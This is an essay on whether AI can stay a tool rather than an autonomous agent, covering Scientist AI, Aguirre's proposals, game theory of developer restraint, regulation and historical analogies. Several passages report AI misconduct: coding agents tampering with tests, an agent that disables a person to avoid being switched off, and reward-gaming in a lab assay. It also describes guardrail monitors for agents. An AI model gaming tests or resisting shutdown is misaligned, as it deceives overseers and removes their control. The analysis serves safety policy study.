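Bengio and colleagues describe several ways to keep Scientist AI from acquiring goals. One is to fix its training objective so that events in the world can't affect it. A coding agent can raise its reward by tampering with the tests, but Scientist AI could raise its score only by giving better probabilities for data that already exist.

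Predictions can still change the world if people read them. If a respected AI system said that a bank had a 60% chance of failing, customers might withdraw their money and make the bank fail. Training that rewarded accurate forecasts could then reward forecasts that make themselves come true. To avoid this, the system can predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. This removes the incentive to manipulate, but the answer may be less useful to a regulator, who wants to know what will happen after people read it.

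The training objective is also meant to have a single best solution, the correct probabilities given the data. This should remove the ambiguity that lets a coding agent learn to pass tests instead of writing working programs. More computing power should bring the system closer to that solution, so Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to become safer as computing power increases. They cite evidence that current systems instead become more prone to deception.

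However, no real system would reach the best solution. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that full optimisation may need enormous computing power, and that their strong guarantee holds only as computing power keeps increasing. A system that is nearly perfect on average could still be badly wrong about a rare but dangerous question. Users could infer from the guarantee that further training should help, but not whether they had done enough.

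In June 2025, Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI, with about $30 million from donors. The paper sets out a research plan and doesn't report on a working system. To show that the plan works, LawZero would need a model whose probabilities are reliable even on unfamiliar questions. For example, if the model gives a 10% risk to each of a thousand events, about a hundred should happen. LawZero would also need to show that the model's answers stay honest when a false answer would affect what people do next.

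### Checking other systems, and running in a loop

Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other developers build. The agent suggests an action, and Scientist AI estimates the probability that it will cause harm. Software blocks the action if that probability is above a limit people have set. This makes autonomous agents safer, but they can still act without a person's approval, so the combined system is more than a tool.

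The limit must account for how often the agent acts. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each may have up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, it could take up to one harmful action a day on average, even if every estimate is correct. The guardrail must also assess actions together, because buying two chemicals on different days may be harmless in each case but supply the ingredients for a poison.

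A programmer can make Scientist AI part of an agent without changing the model. This only requires a scaffold, here a short script that prompts the model for the available action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, and prompts it again with the result.

Such an agent could also have instrumental goals. Suppose the script queries the model for the action most likely to get coffee delivered, and a person might switch off the robot on the way. The correct answer may be to disable that person. The model can give this answer without wanting anything or deceiving anyone. A second query about the probability of harm would reveal the danger, but only if the programmer includes it.

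Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could run Scientist AI in such a loop, perhaps for military or economic purposes. They call for technical guardrails, security around its use, and legal restrictions. The design may prevent a system from developing aims that nobody gave it, but it can't stop a user from giving it an aim, so keeping the system a tool also requires limits on how people use it.

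The agent in this example would be volitional only in the loosest sense. It would still be easier to correct than one that learned its goal through training, because its goal is written in the script, where a person can read, change or delete it. That would not help the victims of an owner who didn't want to correct it.

Bengio and colleagues also hope that Scientist AI could help researchers build superintelligent AI more safely, since they consider it particularly dangerous to use agents for this work. AI could remain only a tool if the resulting system is also non-agentic, but Scientist AI could instead be a safer route to a superintelligent agent.

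### Leaving out one of three properties

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes a rule that could apply to many designs: a system is dangerous when it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence at levels that match or exceed those of the most capable people. Aguirre takes these three words as the meaning of the letters in AGI, and defines intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he recommends not building uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence, while continuing to build many other forms of AI.

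A developer can satisfy the test by leaving out autonomy, generality or intelligence. AlphaGo was autonomous and superhuman, but only at Go. A small language model in an automatic customer service system may be autonomous and fairly general without being very intelligent. A brilliant scientific adviser may be both general and intelligent but, unlike the other two, always needs a person to act on its advice.

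The test rules out less than a ban on agents would. It allows autonomous cars and factory robots, for example, as long as they stay narrow. But it does rule out a general assistant that can take over a skilled person's whole job, which is close to the goal in OpenAI's Charter. Aguirre combines the test with enforcement measures because companies have strong reasons to want such an assistant.

Some of the three properties are easier to add later than others. Turning AlphaGo into a general scientist would take years of research and a different kind of system. Making a language model much more intelligent usually takes expensive training. But making a brilliant adviser autonomous may take only a scaffold and some permissions, so an adviser is much closer to failing the test than AlphaGo is, though each lacks one property. A regulator would have to look at the whole system in use, since the same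 model can pass in one product and fail in another.

Two systems that each pass can also fail when someone connects them. Suppose a general adviser can only recommend purchases, and a separate, narrow program places orders automatically and can do nothing else. If the program accepts the recommendations without asking a person, together they form a general, intelligent system that spends money autonomously.

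In an earlier chapter, *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre describes another way people could lose control. He imagines a chief executive whose competitors use AGI to make faster and better decisions. The executive's own system repeatedly gives good advice, often working in ways the executive can't follow. Aguirre asks when the human role will "be reduced to clicking 'yes, go ahead'". He intends this as a warning about AGI, but an adviser that passes his test could have the same effect. Low autonomy is a useful limit only if people can understand and refuse the advice, and sometimes do refuse it.

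### A tool-based path to 2035

The Tool AI Pathway, a scenario published in August 2025, describes a possible world in 2035 where AI systems are powerful and controllable but have limited agency. It explores whether such systems could provide many of the benefits that people expect from AGI. The scenario was published by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports research on emerging technology. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts including Aguirre, the economist Anton Korinek and the DeepMind researcher Joel Leibo.

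In this future, companies work to make assistants more capable instead of more autonomous. People bring problems and data to the systems, receive help, and remain responsible for decisions. The milestones are social as well as technological, and include national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, fleets of robots and automated factories. The funds pay dividends to citizens, so people would have some income from automation even if it reduced their wages.

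Automated factories and fleets of robots presumably act autonomously to some extent, without people approving every movement. This scenario resembles Aguirre's proposal, where narrow systems may act while general ones advise. Autonomy could spread if companies gradually gave the factories' control systems more kinds of decisions to make. A system that began by moving boxes might later choose suppliers, negotiate prices and decide what to produce.

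For this scenario to hold, developers would need to keep investing in tools for a decade, even when a more autonomous version could earn more, and customers would need to accept slower work throughout. Better models would make both harder, because each improvement in an adviser also improves the agent that somebody could build from it. Erkers discusses the trade-off between safety and speed in *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI* (2025), a podcast from the Future of Life Institute. Poverty would also remain a problem in this scenario. Dividends could help, depending on how much of the automated economy the funds owned.

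The Foresight Institute describes its scenarios as "not predictions or endorsements". It worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to turn important milestones into forecasting questions, which makes parts of the scenarios easier to check as 2035 approaches, and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. In a comment under the institute's announcement, a member of the project team reported that people seemed to see tool AI mostly as an interim solution that would keep open the option of building AGI later.

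### Finding an antibiotic

Drug discovery is a good test of how much would be lost with a tool-only design, because it combines calculation that AI can do quickly with experiments and trials that take years. New antibiotics would be especially valuable. According to OpenAI, discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s produced nearly two thirds of the classes still in use, and bacteria keep developing resistance to them.

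Suppose a laboratory wants to treat a resistant infection. It could use the same AI model in either of two ways.

| Stage | Tool-only design | Autonomous design |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a weakness in the bacterium | AI ranks the options; a scientist chooses | AI chooses |
| Designing molecules | AI designs and simulates thousands without asking | The same |
| Making and testing them | A chemist approves each batch; robots carry out the work | AI orders materials and runs the robots |
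| Choosing a candidate for animal tests | AI estimates benefits and risks; a scientist chooses | AI chooses |
| Trials in people | AI drafts a plan; doctors, ethics committees and regulators decide | AI manages more of the work, but the same people decide |

The tool may simulate any number of molecules, because a simulation affects no one. People have to step in when the system's choices would use up materials, produce a physical substance or put someone at risk. Both designs also keep people in charge of the trials, because current law requires it.

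Suppose finding a candidate takes 40 rounds of making and testing molecules. Each round takes six days, so the autonomous system finishes in 240 days. In the tool-only design, a chemist spends an extra day checking each batch, which adds 40 days. If choosing the target and choosing the final candidate each take an extra month, the total delay is 100 days. If animal tests then take one year and trials take six, the autonomous project lasts about seven years and eight months, and the tool-only project takes less than 4% longer.

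These numbers are illustrative, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact values as long as the trials take years. However fast the AI works, researchers have to wait to see whether patients recover and whether side effects appear. For most of the project, human decisions add only a small delay compared with that wait.

The delay matters more if other stages become faster. If robots could make and test a batch in one day instead of six, a one-day check would double the length of each round. If simulations became good enough to replace most animal tests and trials, the 100 days might be a large part of the total. In an epidemic, many people could die because of a 100-day delay, even if it were a small percentage of the project's length. The laboratory could reduce the delay by letting a chemist approve several rounds at once, or by requiring approval only for substances outside an agreed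 list.

The need for skilled labour could be a bigger obstacle than the delay. A company running 500 such projects would need 20,000 days of chemists' time to check the batches, a year's work for about 90 people. An autonomous system could run many of those projects without them, including in places with few trained chemists. A tool-only design would lose some of this research, along with experiments that continue overnight and at weekends.

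AI that does not act on its own would keep the benefits of better predictions. Suppose one drug candidate in ten currently succeeds in trials, and AI raises this to one in five by recognising harmful or ineffective molecules earlier. A company would then need to test an average of five candidates for each successful drug instead of ten. That would save far more time and money than removing a chemist's checks, and the company would get the same saving whether a person or the AI chose the candidates.

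The checks can also prevent some expensive mistakes. A laboratory might measure success with a dye that glows in living bacteria. An AI system rewarded for reducing the glow could select molecules that disable the dye but leave the bacteria alive, much as Claude sometimes passed software tests without solving the problem. A chemist who looked at the molecules might notice this before the laboratory spent months on them. But the chemist needs time to investigate and enough knowledge to disagree, and may have neither if the AI's reasoning is far beyond human understanding.

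A laboratory that uses AI only as a tool could become autonomous without buying a new model. After 30 good batches, the manager might decide that the chemist no longer needs to check each one and have a programmer connect the model's recommendations directly to the robots. The model would still take in data and return a list of molecules. A restriction on the model alone would not cover this change, so the restriction would also have to specify who can order the laboratory to make the next batch.

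## What could keep developers to tools

A laboratory working alone could decide to keep its chemist in charge. A developer with competitors also has to guess what they will do. Some developers may want everyone to build only tools, but build agents themselves because they don't trust their rivals to hold back. Others would build agents even if everyone else stopped. These two groups respond to different restraints, although they look the same from outside.

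### When the choice depends on a rival

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to build highly autonomous systems or hold back. The table shows how much one of them values each outcome, counting profit, safety and whatever else it cares about.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Developer builds | 2 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3q on average, and building is worth 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1. Holding back is better when 3q exceeds q + 1, which means q is above one half. So two developers who would both prefer a world of tools can still build agents because each thinks the other probably will.

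If the payoff from building alone is 4 instead of 2, building is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1, which is always 1 more than holding back is worth. The developer therefore does better by building, whatever it believes about the rival. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the version with a payoff of 2 an assurance game.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI industry as being in a prisoner's dilemma, but much of what it reports fits an assurance game better. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", saying that competitive pressure prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. Anthropic has offered to slow or pause if its competitors verifiably do the same, a promise that a developer in a true prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to keep.

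Promises are easy to make, however, and both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after calling for a slower pace. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic released two in November 2026. The releases don't show which game the companies are playing, because a developer that distrusts its rivals would keep building in either. A company's behavior after a rival has verifiably stopped would be more informative.

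Anthropic has slowed some of its own work without waiting for other developers. It put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that it also delayed using an advanced model internally and planned to move another 100 employees to safety and security work. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable. Amodei's answer would help show whether he prefers joint restraint to winning.

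The payoffs also differ between companies. Manton Reece (2026) points out in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* that a pause would leave the current leader in front with its revenue still coming in. A start-up like Recursive Superintelligence, which exists to automate research, would have little left to do. The leading companies therefore seem to be in an assurance game with too little trust, while those trying to catch up seem to be in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. Trust is also harder to achieve with more companies. If a developer has four rivals and gives each an independent 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 41%.

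In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre disputes the payoff of 4. He argues that whoever gets AGI first would also have to stop everyone else from getting it, and that rival governments would foresee this and might attack. If he is right, developers who expect a large prize for building alone are overestimating it, and persuading them of this could deter them as much as changing the law.

Cheating also benefits a developer less when rivals can find out and respond. If two developers both hold back for three rounds, each gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. If one builds alone in the first round and both build after that, the first gets 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. But if one round of building produced AI that improved itself and secured a permanent lead, the rival's response would come too late. An agreement would therefore be easier to sustain before AI research is fully automated than after.

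### Making autonomy expensive

A penalty on building can lead developers to hold back even where trust can't. Suppose a developer expects a penalty f if it builds, whatever its rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma, building is then worth 3q + 1 − f, so holding back is the better choice when f is above 1. In the assurance game, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the trust required for holding back from one half to one quarter.

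Aguirre would impose such a cost through liability. His proposals in *How to not build AGI*, a later chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, apply the strictest rules to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. If an AI agent deleted a hospital's records, strict liability would require the hospital to show only that the agent caused the damage. Under ordinary fault-based liability, the hospital would also have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Aguirre would also let the hospital recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible, and would make executives personally liable for gross negligence.

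The law would reward developers for making tools, because a developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is weak, narrow or passive. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* defines a passive system as one with very little ability to carry out complex tasks without direct human involvement, "even under modest modification". If courts ignored that last condition, a company could easily get around the law by removing an agent's scaffold and selling it as a tool. But adding a scaffold is a modest modification, so applying the condition strictly may disqualify almost every highly capable language model, and developers would then lose the reward for keeping a strong general model as an adviser.

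Liability also works poorly for damage larger than a company can pay for. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but a company worth $100 billion can lose at most that much, so its expected loss is $100 million. A start-up with few assets has even less to lose. Personal and criminal liability can add some deterrence, but not for people the courts can't reach.

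Amodei also wants both regulation and liability, but he would keep liability fault-based, and he doesn't think obeying an AI law should protect a company from being sued. Aguirre would eventually let compliance with regulation provide that protection. His version gives companies more certainty, but it makes victims depend on the regulator having written good rules.

### Counting computation

Training a powerful model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. Aguirre would therefore limit the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into a system. His starting limits are 10²⁷ FLOP in total for any model output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second while a system runs. Roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed would reach the per-second limit, and at that rate they would reach the total limit in about 116 days. Companies would have to report models at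 a hundredth of either limit.

The count would include every computation that could have changed the output. If a developer trained a small model on answers from a large one, the large model's training would count too. Agents that exchanged messages would share one count, so a company couldn't avoid the limit by splitting a system into thousands of agents.

The counting stops where a person has significantly changed the input. If AI carried out the research alone, computation would accumulate from one model to the next, but a real human contribution would restart the count. This gives developers a reason to keep people involved, but also a reason to have someone make a token change. Regulators would have to judge which changes were significant, which is much less objective than adding up operations.

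Apart from this, the limits are mainly a way to prevent superintelligence, and they wouldn't measure autonomy. A model well below them could run as an agent, and a model above them could be used only to give advice.

Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after three years a developer could do with 10²⁷ FLOP what once took eight times as much. Aguirre acknowledges this problem and suggests lowering the limit as algorithms improve. Cheaper and faster chips would also bring smaller clusters under the rules, so regulators would have to watch more owners and would face more complaints about surveillance.

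### Permission before building

Licensing could target autonomy more directly. Aguirre proposes tiers based on how many of the three properties a system has to a high degree. If a system had two, as a brilliant general adviser would, its developer would have to register its training with the government and pass independent audits before release. If a system had all three, its developer would need approval before training it, and would have to show that people could control it and that nobody could remove its off switch. Systems above the computing limits would be illegal unless countries agreed to lift those limits.

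Under these rules, a company that turned an adviser into an agent would face a harder application, so a company in a hurry might keep it as a tool. But Aguirre's test for strong autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous, which raises the same problem as his definition of "passive". By 2026 many coding agents arguably had all three properties, so the scheme would have to start with products people use every day.

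Amodei's proposed law is less restrictive. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. The government could block models it considered unsafe.

He would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop a more advanced one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Even if AI did everything else instantly, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations of models a year, and a 14-day wait about 26. Neither would slow a company much if it already took months to produce each model. The wait guards against much faster self-improvement, but it doesn't limit how much of the research the model could do afterward.

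Mowshowitz supports these ideas but doubts that audits and risk reports would have "teeth". He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a Californian law but treats another as its real policy. A company could pass an audit of its paperwork while giving agents more freedom than the auditor realised.

A licence also has to cover systems that a company never sells. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, but that he thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but the most autonomous agents would still operate inside the laboratories.

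### Checking whether rivals comply

In an assurance game, developers need evidence that others are holding back. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that a company set itself a safe speed limit, but be allowed to break it to avoid falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious" competitor. If two companies each considered the other less cautious, both could use the exception, and neither limit would hold. Someone both companies trusted would have to judge which was less cautious.

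In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they regulate. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October 2026. OpenAI has promised to give evaluators the same kind of access. Mowshowitz says neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

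Evaluators could in principle check whether people still approve an agent's important actions, but so far their task is to check safety practices and report incidents. Even if they found that every company was being careful, the companies couldn't simply agree to slow down together, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would require government support.

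Agreements between governments are harder still. Aguirre proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, to monitor chips and computation. Chips could report their location, connect only to approved chips, or stop working unless a regulator renewed their permission. He thinks existing AI chips have the hardware for a first version of these controls. Under his plan, the United States would pause first but could resume if other countries didn't join.

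Countries that can make their own advanced chips are best able to evade chip controls. Others could buy smuggled chips, a practice that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged to the US Senate, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. An inspector would also have trouble telling from a chip's activity whether it was running an adviser or an agent. Chip controls are therefore much better for verifying a limit on computation than a promise to build only tools.

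Neither government seems close to such an agreement. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes President Trump rejecting a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei does want the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips while asking China to cooperate on safety. The restrictions may preserve an American lead, but they also make it harder for China to believe that both sides would show restraint.

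### Refusal by employees and the public

AI companies depend on a small number of specialists, who could refuse to build highly autonomous systems. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees, did not go that far. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Fortune, 2026). The letter sought the ability to slow down later and did not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. Employees may have less influence later, because a company whose AI leads much of its research has less to lose if researchers leave.

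Workers outside the industry could have more power. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, argue that rapid job losses could lead labour movements around the world to demand a ban on advanced AI research. They expect gradual losses to be less likely to lead to such demands, because workers who lose their jobs one at a time tend to blame themselves. They also warn that investors could keep funding research during an unpopular ban and then release much more powerful systems when it ended.

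Their strategy requires AI to replace many workers before the ban, and they accept that allowing this harm would be "ethically dubious". People would also have to give up a tool-only future for a while in the hope of getting it back. By then, many firms would have reorganised around agents and would lobby to keep them.

Customers can refuse agents more easily than workers can, but large companies have been adopting them. Voters may be less willing to accept them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, after an election in which voters said they were unhappy about AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Trump could veto the ban if Congress passed it, and a general agent short of superintelligence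 could still be highly autonomous.

### What the rules limit at the end of 2026

Governments and companies have adopted many rules on AI, but few of them limit autonomy.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general models | Applies | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Postponed | People must be able to oversee and stop the system | Two people must confirm a remote biometric identification |
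| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Safety plans, incident reports | None |
| Illinois law on AI in therapy | In force | A licensed professional must approve treatment plans | AI may not make therapeutic decisions independently |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, outside audits, board review | None |
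| US-China arrangements | Hotline for incidents, further talks | Communication | None |

The EU requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which is weaker than requiring a person to approve their actions, because someone who can stop a system at any time may still let it run all day. A stricter rule for biometric identification bars anyone from acting on a match until two people have checked it, although governments can exempt the police and border authorities. EU data protection law also gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means.

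The Illinois law and these European rules come closest to a legal requirement that AI remain a tool, but they apply to certain decisions rather than to AI systems in general. Lawmakers could extend this approach to more fields without defining "highly autonomous", and many professions already have rules about who may sign what. But most of what agents do, including writing software and researching AI, isn't a regulated decision.

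The White House accord covers the leading American developers but has no legal force (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as an alternative to regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also promised controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Such controls might have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but a company can comply and still authorise its agents to do almost anything.

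The US government can also act without a new AI law. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials assessed its capabilities. The government held back commercially valuable products at short notice, but it did so because of their capabilities rather than their autonomy.

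Some critics don't want AI companies to set the pace of development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition increases the danger, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself when Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa goes further and doubts that Anthropic's offer to slow down is genuine. Their suspicion is reasonable, but it is also a reason for outside verification, which the companies now say they accept.

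### Human cloning and the hydrogen bomb

People who think a tool-only future is possible often point to technologies that societies have chosen not to use. Keep the Future Human mentions human bioengineering, and cloning is the best-known example. Soon after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned cloning human babies, and nobody is known to have produced one since. The United States never passed a federal ban, so law can't be the only reason.

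Cloning a person would have brought little profit or military power, so a country that allowed it would have gained no decisive lead over one that didn't. It was also dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. Couples who wanted children had other options. In the two-developer game, a developer would have done much worse by building alone than by holding back, even if it expected others to build. The rule was also simple. In some countries, scientists could clone embryos for research as long as nobody implanted them.

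The hydrogen bomb is a closer match to the competitive pressure on AI. In 1949, scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission recommended against developing it. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build one, and thought the United States could probably detect a rival's test. In January 1950, President Truman decided to go ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear bomb the next year. Soviet scientists had been working on the problem before Truman's decision, so an American pledge might not have stopped them.

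The pledge resembled Anthropic's offer to slow down if competitors verifiably do too, but a nuclear test is much easier to detect than a company giving its agents more freedom. Anthropic modeled its offer on the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed thousands of these missiles under a 1987 treaty, and inspectors could count them. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking the treaty. Inspectors could also count AI chips, but a company can turn an adviser into an agent without changing the number of chips.

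Human cloning is therefore a poor comparison for highly autonomous AI, which is profitable, may be useful in war, and is already on sale. The comparison works better for volitional AI in the strongest sense, because few customers would pay for a system that pursued aims nobody gave it. A ban on deliberately building such systems would cost companies little, but it wouldn't prevent a system built to be autonomous from developing its own aims by accident.

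## Whether a minority of builders would be enough

Even if laws, liability and caution persuade nearly every developer to build only tools, a few may still build something else. Many people who doubt that AI will remain a tool think a few would be enough. For them to be right, someone must want an autonomous or volitional system and be able to build it, and the result must matter in a world full of capable tools. People tend to argue only about whether someone would want to build one, perhaps because that question seems answerable with simple arithmetic.

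### The chance that at least one builder goes ahead

Suppose N builders decide independently, and each has a probability p of going ahead. Each holds back with probability 1 − p, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

| Number of builders (N) | Chance that each goes ahead (p) | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
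| 20 | 5% | 64% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 200 | 1% | 87% |

Even if each of 200 builders is 99% likely to hold back, there is about an 87% chance that at least one won't, assuming they decide independently. The chance is the same for twenty builders over ten years if each has a fresh 1% chance of going ahead every year.

Epoch AI's count of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a rough guide to N. The first such model was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If trends continue, there will be around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The number of builders will be smaller, because one company can train several of these models.

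The formula is misleading if builders' decisions are linked, as they usually are, because builders share laws, investors and news. Suppose there is an 80% chance that governments enforce a treaty well enough to stop all 20 builders, and that if they fail, each builder has a 25% chance of going ahead. Each builder's overall chance is still 5%, but the chance that at least one goes ahead falls from the formula's 64% to 20%. If all 20 always made the same decision, the chance that at least one goes ahead would be 5%.

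Links between builders' decisions can also raise the figure. A builder might go ahead because its rivals' restraint leaves it alone in a profitable market. If exactly one of the 20 always did this, and each was equally likely to be the one, each would have a 5% chance of going ahead, but one of them certainly would. So if each builder has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one goes ahead could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. To narrow that range, we need to know why a builder would go ahead when others hold back.

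### When the most optimistic builder decides

A builder could go ahead without being greedy or malicious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, but can each act without the others' consent. Each member estimates the value of an action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. The member with the highest estimate therefore decides for the group. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

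In one of their examples, the true value of the action is −1, and members' errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single member has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one member makes this mistake is about 50% in a group of four and 97% in a group of 20. As the group grows, its average estimate becomes more reliable, but its highest estimate tends to be further from the truth.

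One magazine was enough to make the secret of the hydrogen bomb public. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy.

A member who understands the curse can correct for it. A developer could reason that its decision matters only if everyone else has held back, in which case the others may have noticed a problem that it missed. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each member of a group of four should act only if it estimates the action's value at more than 1, which is one standard deviation of the estimation errors. The group could also decide by majority vote, which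 in the model works almost as well as knowing the true value.

A vote on autonomous AI would be harder to arrange. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote limited to those able to act would leave out anyone who decided early that the project was a bad idea and so never developed the ability. They also imagine a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. A vote can correct honest mistakes, but it would not restrain such a builder.

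Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support discouraging people from acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, even though most officials with access to them would probably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission to defend unilateral action. The defence may be right about Ellsberg, but it gives no reason to expect fewer dissenting builders, since a society that admires people who defied the majority will probably produce more of them.

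The model also assumes that members disagree only because some have made errors. But some advocates of AI with its own aims know the arguments against it and still want humanity to have successors, so sharing information with them would change little.

Other people may have stranger or darker motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) suggests that some people who lose their livelihoods to automation may want revenge, and that some who grow attached to chatbots will demand autonomy for them. It also notes that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3% of the population. Hardly any of them would try to build a dangerous AI system, so 3% would be far too high a value for p. But if 100,000 people were able to build one, a p of only 1 in 100,000 would give a 63% chance that at least one tried. The number of people able to build one therefore matters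 as much as the number who want to.

### The cost of training a model or converting one

Few organisations can afford to train one of the strongest models from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million on training Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. An earlier Epoch study forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's data up to July 2026, by which time the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's.

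The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs for models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research.

A company that follows the leaders can skip some of those experiments. Denain and Wu report that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million on research computing, each over about a year. Followers can read what the leaders publish or train their own models on the leaders' output. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its models. Denain and Wu have data on only three companies, so they don't draw a firm conclusion about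 how much followers save. But even if most companies sold only tools, they would still make it cheaper for others to build agents, because a company can learn from a rival's AI adviser as well as from an agent.

Most dissenters wouldn't need to train a model, because they could download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can run and modify. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

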